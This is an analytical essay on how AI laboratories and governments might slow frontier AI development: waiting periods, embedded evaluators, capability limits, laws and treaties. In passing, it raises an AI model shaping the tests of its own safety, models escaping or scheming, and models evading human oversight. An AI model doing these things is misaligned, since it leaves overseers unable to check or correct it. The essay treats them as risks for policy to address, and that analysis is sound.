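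OpenAI wrote in its 30 November statement that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that it had paused without knowing what standards its rivals were following. Business Standard reports that OpenAI now wants common standards, so that companies with longer testing don't lose out to faster ones. OpenAI gave no figure for the cost, and a company asking for industry-wide rules has some reason to stress it. But the claim is plausible, since several rivals were within a few months of OpenAI. Fortune (2026) had described the two companies in early September as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers.

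OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes measurements that OpenAI had published by November, which included GPT-6.2 and a further internal model. Both may have finished their first stage of training before the pause. Their existence suggests that OpenAI lost some time and one product but kept developing stronger models.

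### What fourteen days would cost

Anthropic's waiting period, which Amodei announced on 30 November, comes closest to a commitment against early deferral. For 14 days after training a model stronger than any before it, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. He wants the law to require every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days.

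If a laboratory trains a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait takes up about 12% of that time. The laboratory would lose all 14 days only if capabilities research stopped, but staff can continue it with the previous model. Let s be the speed of research with the new model divided by its speed with the previous one. During the wait, staff do as much research as they would do in 14/s days with the new model, so the laboratory loses 14 × (1 − 1/s) days.

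| Speed with the new model, compared with the old one | Days lost per model | Share of a 120-day cycle | Days lost per year, with three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 | 1% | 4 |
| 1.25 times | 2.8 | 2% | 8 |
| 2 times | 7 | 6% | 21 |
| 10 times | 12.6 | 11% | 38 |

METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that the second row is about right. If the roughly twofold speed-up since the earlier baseline came from three generations of models, each generation sped up research by a factor of about 1.26. The third row matches reports from staff that the newest internal model had doubled their productivity within a few months. In practice the loss should be smaller than in either row, because much research has to wait for experiments no matter which model designs them.

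A rule that delays work by about a week a year is easy for one laboratory to keep, even with a rival three months behind. The delay grows if research starts to accelerate by itself, but it can't exceed 14 days per model, or about six weeks a year. The laboratory therefore knows in advance the most time it could lose.

However, the rule gives the laboratory little extra time. In the earlier worked example, two weeks of checking would lower the danger from the laboratory's own AI from 30% to about 25.7% and add 0.9 points of danger from outside, for a total of 26.6%. Waiting until the best date to defer would lower the total to 15.7%. Even the small reduction from two weeks depends on staff spending that time on checks, but the rule, as Amodei describes it, restricts what the model may do without requiring anyone to test it.

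### The line around safety work

Alignment, security and safety work are exempt from the 14 days. The exemption is sensible, because a safety team can't study a model it isn't allowed to run, and security staff need the best available tool to find weaknesses before an attacker does. But it also lets the new model do alignment research, where errors are hardest to notice, from the first day. The model could help design the tests that decide whether it is safe to use in capabilities research on day 15, and the rule would let staff accept those tests without checking them.

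Techtrenches.dev objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety work and capabilities work. Some jobs clearly fall on one side, such as searching for stolen passwords or tuning a model to score higher on a coding benchmark, but others are harder to classify. If the new model rewrites the software that runs experiments so that they finish twice as fast, both the safety and capabilities teams will benefit, and an engineer could honestly record the job as safety work.

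Amodei's essay answers that an evaluator could judge where the line falls. Techtrenches.dev replies that the essay doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days, record which jobs the new model worked on or publish the record. Anthropic could meet most of this objection with little extra work because it already keeps logs of what its AI agents do. It could give an evaluator the date each training run ended and a list of every job the model did in the following two weeks, with the reason for each exemption. The evaluator could then publish how many exemptions looked doubtful.

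The trigger also needs to be more precise. A laboratory decides for itself whether a model advances the frontier, and it could use an unfinished version before training officially ends. If the laboratory instead set a benchmark score in advance and applied the commitment to any version of the model that reached it, an evaluator could determine when the commitment took effect.

The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. This step may matter more, because it could have given people time to examine the model before most staff used it. If Anthropic published the length of that delay and the reason for it, that would be better evidence about deferral than the date of any public release.

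### A delay that outsiders can't date

The same announcement postponed pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment, and Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one prompted the decision. During the delay Anthropic has repaired over 18,000 security flaws in the systems it uses internally, though it is hard to judge that number without knowing how serious the flaws were. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computer clusters to make theft harder, and has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and monitoring.

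Amodei defends the length of the delay by comparing it with the short gaps between leading companies. He calls six weeks "substantial", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. In a footnote to his essay, he concedes that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time. If that research made up a third of it, the net delay would be four weeks.

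Techtrenches.dev asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know whether the delay happened. Outsiders did not see the original November date and will not see when training starts. A laboratory could describe an ordinary scheduling problem as a safety measure. Anthropic also expected all the capacity from its large SpaceXAI contract to arrive in December, so a January start might have suited it for other reasons, although there is no evidence that this influenced the decision.

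techtrenches.dev itself partly answers the objection. Anthropic had told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The blog therefore accepts that there was a delay, and treats the October and November statements as describing the same one. But the prospectus doesn't show how long the run would have been delayed anyway, or how much of the delay was for safety. METR's team was inside Anthropic until 29 October and may have seen the schedule, so Anthropic could ask it to confirm the original date.

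Anthropic also decides when to resume. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, which is better than resuming on a fixed date whether or not the work is finished. But he hasn't given outsiders a way to judge whether progress is satisfactory. A short list of conditions, such as withstanding an attempted theft by hired attackers, would solve this. The company would then have to explain itself if it started training with a condition unmet.

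The blog's last complaint is that products kept arriving on schedule. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the share listing. It's true that customers didn't notice the delay, but that doesn't show it cost Anthropic nothing. Postponing pretraining reduces what Anthropic can sell several months later, and the company can't know now what its rivals will be selling then.

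### Letting evaluators in

Almost every objection to Anthropic's rules stems from outsiders being unable to check them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei admitted that Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) calls this the most important line in Amodei's essay. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees. OpenAI promised to do the same.

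Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators should be able to observe models during training, follow decisions, speak to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. It also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

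On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had started receiving this kind of access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

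Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval before they publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Reaching these terms took some pressure. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. Mowshowitz calls the pledges excellent but concludes that they have "not entirely survived contact with reality", since neither company is giving evaluators the full access that employees have.

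Anthropic also cited commercial sensitivity for its redactions to METR's November report, since evidence of how fast AI research is accelerating can show rivals how to speed up. A commitment on deferral would have less of this problem, because an evaluator could confirm that people reviewed a change to a model's training, and publish how long the review took, without describing the change.

The team's small size is another weakness. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their capacity keeping up with its documents. Anthropic has about 880 employees for each member of METR's team. Krell compares this with large banks, which have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

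He is right about a general audit, but six people could check a narrow promise. For the 14-day rule, they would need the end date of each training run, the log of jobs and a sample of the exemptions. Checking these would take perhaps a few days per model. A laboratory that wants outsiders to believe its promises could therefore start with ones specific enough for a small team to confirm.

Independence is harder to arrange. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and it may not invite back one that publishes an embarrassing report. METR has at least shown that it will disagree in public. It judged that Anthropic's public account understated how much Anthropic's research had accelerated.

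### Which promises gave way

The promises that Anthropic abandoned were open-ended. Its pause pledge would have lasted until it had adequate safeguards, however long that took. Anthropic made the pledge in 2023, when it didn't know how many rivals would be within a few months of it. By 2026, keeping the pledge could have meant losing its place among the leading laboratories. The company stood to lose more by keeping the pledge as it approached the point where the pledge would apply, and it could rewrite the policy before reaching that point.

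The restrictions that the companies carried out required sacrifices that were known or modest when they decided on them. Anthropic could see what Mythos was before holding it back, and OpenAI's August pause lasted weeks. OpenAI's September pause had no fixed end, but the company could choose when to stop it. Neither company had to keep a promise made by people who hadn't foreseen the circumstances.

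Public attention is another likely explanation. OpenAI acted after incidents that had already reached the press or soon would, while Anthropic removed its pause pledge before that year's escapes and break-ins had come to light. The pause pledge also lasted more than two years before Anthropic dropped it, so a newer rule that has lasted only a few days has not yet passed a comparable test.

Anthropic has also made promises that would be almost impossible to break. In June it offered to slow down if every rival did the same, a condition that techtrenches.dev expected never to be met. Amodei writes in his latest essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but the people who would have to reach that conclusion would lose most by acting on it. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that he was wrong.

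A laboratory acting alone can probably keep a promise if it can calculate the most it could lose by doing so. It should therefore set a maximum length for the hold and publish the conditions for ending it early or extending it. It should be free to tighten the rule immediately but have to wait, perhaps 90 days, before any weakening takes effect. A company that fell behind in February could then not relax its rule until May. By that time the rival's lead might have shrunk, and the company's staff and evaluators would have had three months to object.

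One drawback of the clause is that a laboratory facing a truly reckless rival might need to move faster than 90 days allows. The clause could let an evaluator agree to a shorter notice period in that case. If the laboratory overrode the evaluator, it would at least have to do so in public.

Anthropic's 14-day rule will face its first serious test when the company finishes a frontier model just after a competitor has released a better one. Anthropic will have kept the rule under competitive pressure if people examine the new model before it starts work on its successor on day 15, and METR can confirm when the model was finished and when that work began.

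## Binding several laboratories by agreement or by law

A laboratory acting alone can keep a new model out of its research for two weeks without falling too far behind its rivals, but probably not for three months. If every leading laboratory waited three months, none would fall behind the others. The laboratories could try to arrange this through a conditional pledge, in which each promises to slow down if the others do, or through an agreement or law that punishes any laboratory that doesn't wait.

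Which of these would work depends on how much each laboratory minds losing. In the two-laboratory example, a laboratory that values its rival's safe win at w = 0.7 gets a payoff of 0.81 if both verify and 0.74 if it defers early while the rival verifies. It has no reason to cheat, so a pledge is enough as long as each side believes the other will keep it. Inspections help by giving each laboratory grounds for that belief.

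At w = 0.3, the same laboratory gets 0.62 by keeping the pledge and 0.70 by breaking it. To deter cheating, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed that gain of about 0.09. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must be about 17% of what a safe win is worth to the laboratory, and if they catch one in ten, about 86%. For a laboratory that cares only about winning, the gain is 0.2. With one cheat in ten caught, the penalty would have to be twice the value of winning, which is probably more than the company has to lose, so weak inspection can make a rule unenforceable however large the fine.

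A pledge that depends on every rival also becomes less likely to take effect as the number of rivals grows. If a laboratory thinks each of five rivals is 90% likely to slow down, and the five decide independently, the chance that all of them will is 59%. At 80% each, it is 33%. Anthropic's June offer to slow down if every rival did the same has this weakness. A pledge conditional on only the two closest rivals would have an 81% chance of taking effect at 90% each, though the other three might then catch up.

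### A letter and a one-page accord

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki) and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

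The letter sets no limits that a laboratory could break or that anyone could check. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that laboratories may need to coordinate. Each signatory now knows that the others see the need, and knows that the others know this too. That could matter to laboratories that would verify if they expected their rivals to do so. But signing requires almost nothing, and someone who intended to break an agreement could still want one to exist.

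The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method.

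Those promises don't limit how fast a company may advance or what its AI researchers may do unchecked. A company could stop reviewing its AI researchers' work and still comply, unless its auditor counted human review as one of the controls. The company chooses that auditor, who reports to the company's own board, so rivals might not hear about a failure. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it isn't legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, although Microsoft trains its own large models.

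The accord could still become more useful. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". At one of those meetings, the signatories could ask every auditor to publish the same few figures, such as the share of changes to model training that a person reviewed and how long the reviews took. Each laboratory would then have some evidence about its rivals' checks, which the race models suggest it badly needs.

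### What rivals may legally agree on

Amodei wrote in September that some kinds of coordination that would slow the race are "legally challenging" without government support. The most likely obstacle is competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict with competitors who agree to limit output. An agreement between two laboratories to postpone their next models could look a lot like an agreement between two manufacturers to make fewer goods.

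A safety motive might not protect the laboratories from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to accept a defence that treated competition itself as unreasonable, and left that judgment to Congress. Encouragement from officials isn't a reliable defence either. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies propped up prices with the apparent knowledge of government officials, and the Court still found against them. Trump's signature on the accord therefore wouldn't protect companies that used its meetings to agree on release dates.

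Even a public offer carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to propose terms for ending a price war. The Commission treated the proposal as an invitation to collude, although the rival never accepted. A laboratory that publicly offered to delay a product if a named competitor did the same could face a similar complaint, though a delay for safety is easier to defend than a price rise.

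Laboratories have several options that carry less antitrust risk. Each can decide on its own to slow down and can announce that decision. Rivals can usually share security warnings and methods for testing models, as long as each decides for itself what to sell and when. They can also lobby together for a law that binds them all. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since the *Noerr* case of 1961, even when the law would hurt competitors.

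An agreement that people must review AI-written changes to a model's training lies somewhere in between. It restricts how laboratories work but not how much they sell, so a court would probably weigh its benefits against its effect on competition. The Justice Department could reduce the uncertainty by telling companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, although that wouldn't stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. European law allows some restrictive agreements if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the restriction goes no further than necessary.

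An agreement on verification therefore looks easier to defend than an agreement on speed, and it addresses the problem of early deferral more directly. But if thorough verification takes three months, agreeing to do it means agreeing to a delay, and a competitor or customer could argue that in court.

### A common limit on capability

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to train models beyond a set level of ability until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Altman and Brockman took this up on 30 November in an essay published by OpenAI. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They want limits that change as safety techniques and human abilities improve, with developers showing that safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The first test would be whether people can still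 monitor the models.

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen, with lower scores being better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.69 would mean about 50%.

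According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce major results in cybersecurity and mathematics once they scored below 0.8. Pachocki expects more such jumps between 0.7 and 0.68, but doesn't know what new abilities they will bring. He thinks a wave of basic advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, probably faster than monitoring can improve. As the milestone for passing the first limit, he suggests a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning.

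*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) lists several weaknesses that Pachocki admits in perplexity as a measure. Developers use different training and test data, perplexity doesn't correspond to any useful task, and nobody knows the lowest achievable score. Reasoning step by step also makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same score. A limit on perplexity would have missed most of what OpenAI's models learned to do in that time.

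Comparing laboratories is also awkward because each splits text into tokens differently. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens in OpenAI's system and a model averages 0.8 per token, totaling 800. If a rival splits the same text into 1,300 tokens and its model predicts the text equally well, the total is still 800 but the average is about 0.62. The rival would seem to have passed a limit of 0.68, though its model is no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic look closer to the limit.

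Dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes would remove this difference. Microsoft, which had OpenAI's permission to use the same test data, has already published a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which splits text the way OpenAI does. Anthropic may find it harder to respond. Mowshowitz explains that its quiet period after its share sale lasts until 14 December, and that it would have to worry about why its prospectus left out any such figure.

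Companies usually want a good perplexity score, but a limit based on perplexity would make them want a bad one. In a reply to Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a laboratory could easily worsen its model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim thinks the measure is still harder to manipulate than most. An evaluator could test each model on secret data and compare the result with other tests. A model with poor perplexity but excellent research skills would be suspicious.

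But OpenAI doesn't say in either essay where the first limit should be. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that the November 30 essay doesn't name anyone to verify compliance or any consequence for cheating. OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. If nobody verified the limit, laboratories would be as unsure of one another's standards as OpenAI was when it paused in September.

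A capability limit would affect deferral only indirectly. A laboratory could stop just short of the limit and let its existing model do all its research without human checks. The research would keep producing better methods, which the laboratory could use as soon as the limit rose. Stein-Perlman raises the same concern about theft, because a country that stole both the models and the accumulated methods could end the slowdown at once.

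### A legal waiting period

On the same day as OpenAI's essay, Amodei published an outline for a US law with five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models. Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators. The fourth principle would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Under the fifth, companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. The government could block training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

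The speed limit is the most directly relevant to early deferral. A laboratory would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make later frontier models more capable, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

If a laboratory trains a frontier model every 120 days, the wait covers 50% to 75% of each cycle. The actual loss is smaller, by the same calculation used for Anthropic's 14-day rule.

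| Speed with the new model, compared with the old one | Days lost per model, 60-day wait | Days lost per model, 90-day wait | Share of a 120-day cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 12 | 18 | 10–15% |
| 2 times | 30 | 45 | 25–38% |
| 10 times | 54 | 81 | 45–68% |
| Much faster still | nearly 60 | nearly 90 | 50–75% |

At a speed of 1.25 times, which is roughly what METR's estimate implies for Anthropic, a laboratory that waits to verify three models a year would lose 36 to 54 days. That is too much to give up alone when a rival is three months behind. But if every American laboratory has to wait, each can spend the whole period verifying without losing ground to its domestic rivals.

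In the earlier worked example, two months of verification lowers the danger from a laboratory's own AI from 30% to 15.4%, and three months lowers it to 11%. The outside danger should also grow more slowly if rivals wait too. If it grows by one percentage point a month instead of two, the total danger is 17.4% after two months and 14% after three, compared with 26.6% after the two weeks a laboratory might manage alone.

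As with the 14-day rule, these gains depend on people using the time to check the model. A risk assessment before internal use would help, but Mowshowitz thinks a determined company could probably game any such requirement. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another for its real decisions. A stronger rule would specify what must happen before the wait ends. For example, evaluators might have to confirm that staff have tested the model for scheming and can explain how its training changed.

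Embedded evaluators could catch most simple cheating from the same records they would need for the 14-day rule. The words "significantly greater" leave a bigger gap. A laboratory could improve its model by 5% five times in a row, claim that no single step was significant, and end up with a model about 28% better without ever having waited. Lawmakers could close the gap by comparing each version with the last one that went through the waiting period.

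In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates the rule's effect. He generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. In his model, the 60 to 90 days postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Fourteen days, kept up throughout, would postpone them by about two and four weeks respectively. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining gains only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

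Lifland would make the wait longer. He also prefers capping the computing power companies may spend on AI research to blocking dangerous models, because the science of judging how dangerous a model is remains immature. Under a cap, a laboratory would gain less from dropping its human checks, since it would spend more time waiting for experiments. But as methods improve, the same computing power produces more research, so lawmakers would have to keep lowering the cap. Companies would also have a reason to record research as something else.

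A waiting period depends less on agency staffing than a mandatory government test does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, must evaluate each model before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and a company could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. Under a waiting period, the company waits at least 60 days whether or not any official looks at the model, although the agency still has to act if it wants to extend the wait or verify that the company complied.

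### What existing law requires inside a laboratory

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. The law doesn't require people to check an AI researcher's work, and it doesn't restrict how soon a model may start developing its successor.

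But SB 53 also penalises a developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day rule into that framework, breaking the rule would breach state law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. By the earlier arithmetic, a fine of that size would not deter a laboratory that stood to gain much from cheating, though the publicity might.

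New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows California's approach closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Neither deadline helps with unsound research that nobody has noticed. Unsettled definitions can also delay enforcement. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still hadn't settled which incidents count as "critical".

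The European Union's AI Act carries larger fines, up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, that would be about $2 billion. But most of the Act's duties apply only once a company places a model on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. One of its recitals, which guide how courts read the law, says that models posing systemic risk should always meet the relevant duties. A laboratory using an unreleased model in California could still argue that the Act does not cover it. If that argument succeeded, the Act would have little effect in the months when early deferral does the most damage.

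Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even when they have followed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doesn't think liability is enough on its own. A company can pay for the damage from a hacked database, but it could not pay for a catastrophe that destroyed the company and everyone else.

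### Capture, and a government that wants speed

Some opponents think these proposals mainly protect the companies making them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using public fear to get rules that suited it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a similar argument about the November essay from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He says companies that can afford many lawyers get to write the rules that apply to them, and that Amodei does not address how to control the officials who could switch a model off.

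Rules on testing and reporting could favour large companies, since a small company pays about as much as a large one for the same audit. Anthropic's interests are also mixed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that Amodei's call to slow down doesn't describe the company's own plans for developing or releasing models.

The charge fits the waiting period less well. A start-up that doesn't train frontier models would never have to wait, and it could catch up while the leaders waited. A company seeking protection would probably also ask for exemption from state laws and lawsuits, and Amodei opposes both. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. Amodei proposes a defined administrative process to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models despite "many huge problems" with it, because he trusts companies'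 judgement even less. A fixed waiting period at least gives officials less discretion than a power to decide case by case.

The Trump administration is a more immediate obstacle. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, its terms for the industry are to press ahead, project optimism and police itself. Punto Informatico, in *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, considers a law more likely in the new Democratic-majority Congress, but Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, and therefore many Republican votes.

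The AI Futures Project claims that the government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. A commenter on one of its posts replied that no statute allows this, so an agency would have to stretch an existing law or Congress would have to pass a new one. The commenter is probably right about the law, but the practical preparation may well be as small as the project claims, since officials could ask a handful of companies for their training logs within days.

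Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would remove the final prize from the race, but laboratories might still race to build the most capable AI the law allowed, and dropping checks would help a laboratory get there first.

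In the meantime, voluntary restraint is uneven. Google released four frontier models in about five weeks, up to 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and one of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should set voluntary standards while lawmakers work, because laws take time. But a standard that Google didn't follow would give Anthropic and OpenAI little protection, and they might abandon it before Congress voted.

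### How long the lead over China would last

A law that binds only American laboratories lets Chinese ones catch up. Amodei estimates that the American lead is six to twelve months. If it is six months and Chinese laboratories keep their current speed, a required wait of 60 to 90 days per model would use up the lead in roughly three to five years when each new model makes research 1.25 times as fast. The lead would last 16 to 24 months if each model makes research twice as fast, and nine to thirteen months if ten times as fast. The wait therefore shortens the lead most quickly when research is accelerating fastest, which is also when people most need time to check it.

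Chinese laboratories would probably slow down somewhat if American ones did, because they learn from American models, as ChinaTalk argues. Amodei also wants tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips and more protection against the theft of models. He thinks these measures can preserve enough of a lead for American laboratories to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz considers the lead more important than Amodei does, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up.

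Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown would help but would be far too short. He believes that making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years, and the United States leads China by about a year at most, so it would need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to persuade China that the offer was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China by other means. The project calls this fallback Plan B.

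Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build the technology first. His objection is strongest against a pause in one country. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer matters because Amodei's other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be safe, would also count against a worldwide pause.

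A domestic law plus export controls might provide nearly enough time for safety research if it needs only the extra year or two Amodei mentions, but no plausible lead would be long enough if it needs many years, as Lifland thinks. Neither has shown how long the research will take, and a laboratory's view on this should affect how hard it pushes for a treaty.

### Buying a rival's restraint

A country or laboratory that is behind may have good reason to refuse a slowdown, because a slowdown could lock in the leader's advantage. Suppose that if both sides defer to their AI researchers early, leader A has a 70% chance of winning and follower B has 30%, and a win by either ends in catastrophe 25% of the time. If both verify their AI researchers first, the chance of catastrophe falls to 5%, but A wins 90% of the time because B can no longer take risks to catch up. If each side cares only about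 its own safe win, A prefers verification, which raises its chance of a safe win from 52.5% to 85.5%, while B prefers to race, because verification lowers its chance from 22.5% to 9.5%.

If both laboratories race, B wins safely 0.30 × 0.75 = 22.5% of the time. Under mutual restraint it wins safely only 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time, so it refuses the agreement. The agreement would raise A's chance of a safe win from 52.5% to 85.5%, so A can give up part of that gain and still be better off. If A shares enough technology to raise B's chance of winning under restraint to 35%, B wins safely about 33% of the time and A about 62%, both higher than if they race.

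Both sides gain from the bargain as long as B's chance of winning ends up between about 24% and 45%. The leader gives up part of its lead in exchange for safety, which it values more. If the leader offers a slowdown but refuses to share anything, the follower does better by racing, however sincere the offer.

The shared technology also makes cheating more dangerous, because B would be closer if it broke the agreement. A could hand it over in stages as inspections succeed, starting with methods for aligning and monitoring models, which improve a rival's safety more than its chance of winning. For the United States and China, advanced chips are the obvious thing to trade, but Amodei wants to keep export controls while he pursues an agreement, so he would need to offer something else. Chips are also hard to take back once delivered, while access to computing power in a third country could be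 cut off.

### From a hotline to a treaty

The two governments have begun talks, but with much less ambitious aims. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments had also agreed to continue talking, with the next exchange due by November. A hotline could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit anyone's research, and it can expose cheating only if somebody reports it.

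Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact. Such a pact would depend mainly on the United States and China, because they have most of the leading laboratories. Other countries could supply inspectors whom neither side controls, or refuse to host data centres that don't comply.

The most detailed proposals come from people who think a treaty has to control computing power. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability appear, either in one country or internationally, and argues for starting domestically. The organization's larger plan, set out in the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, is an international agreement controlling what people may do with very large computing clusters. The agreement would slow the discovery of better methods, so most remaining progress would come from using more computing power,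 which inspectors can measure more easily than ideas.

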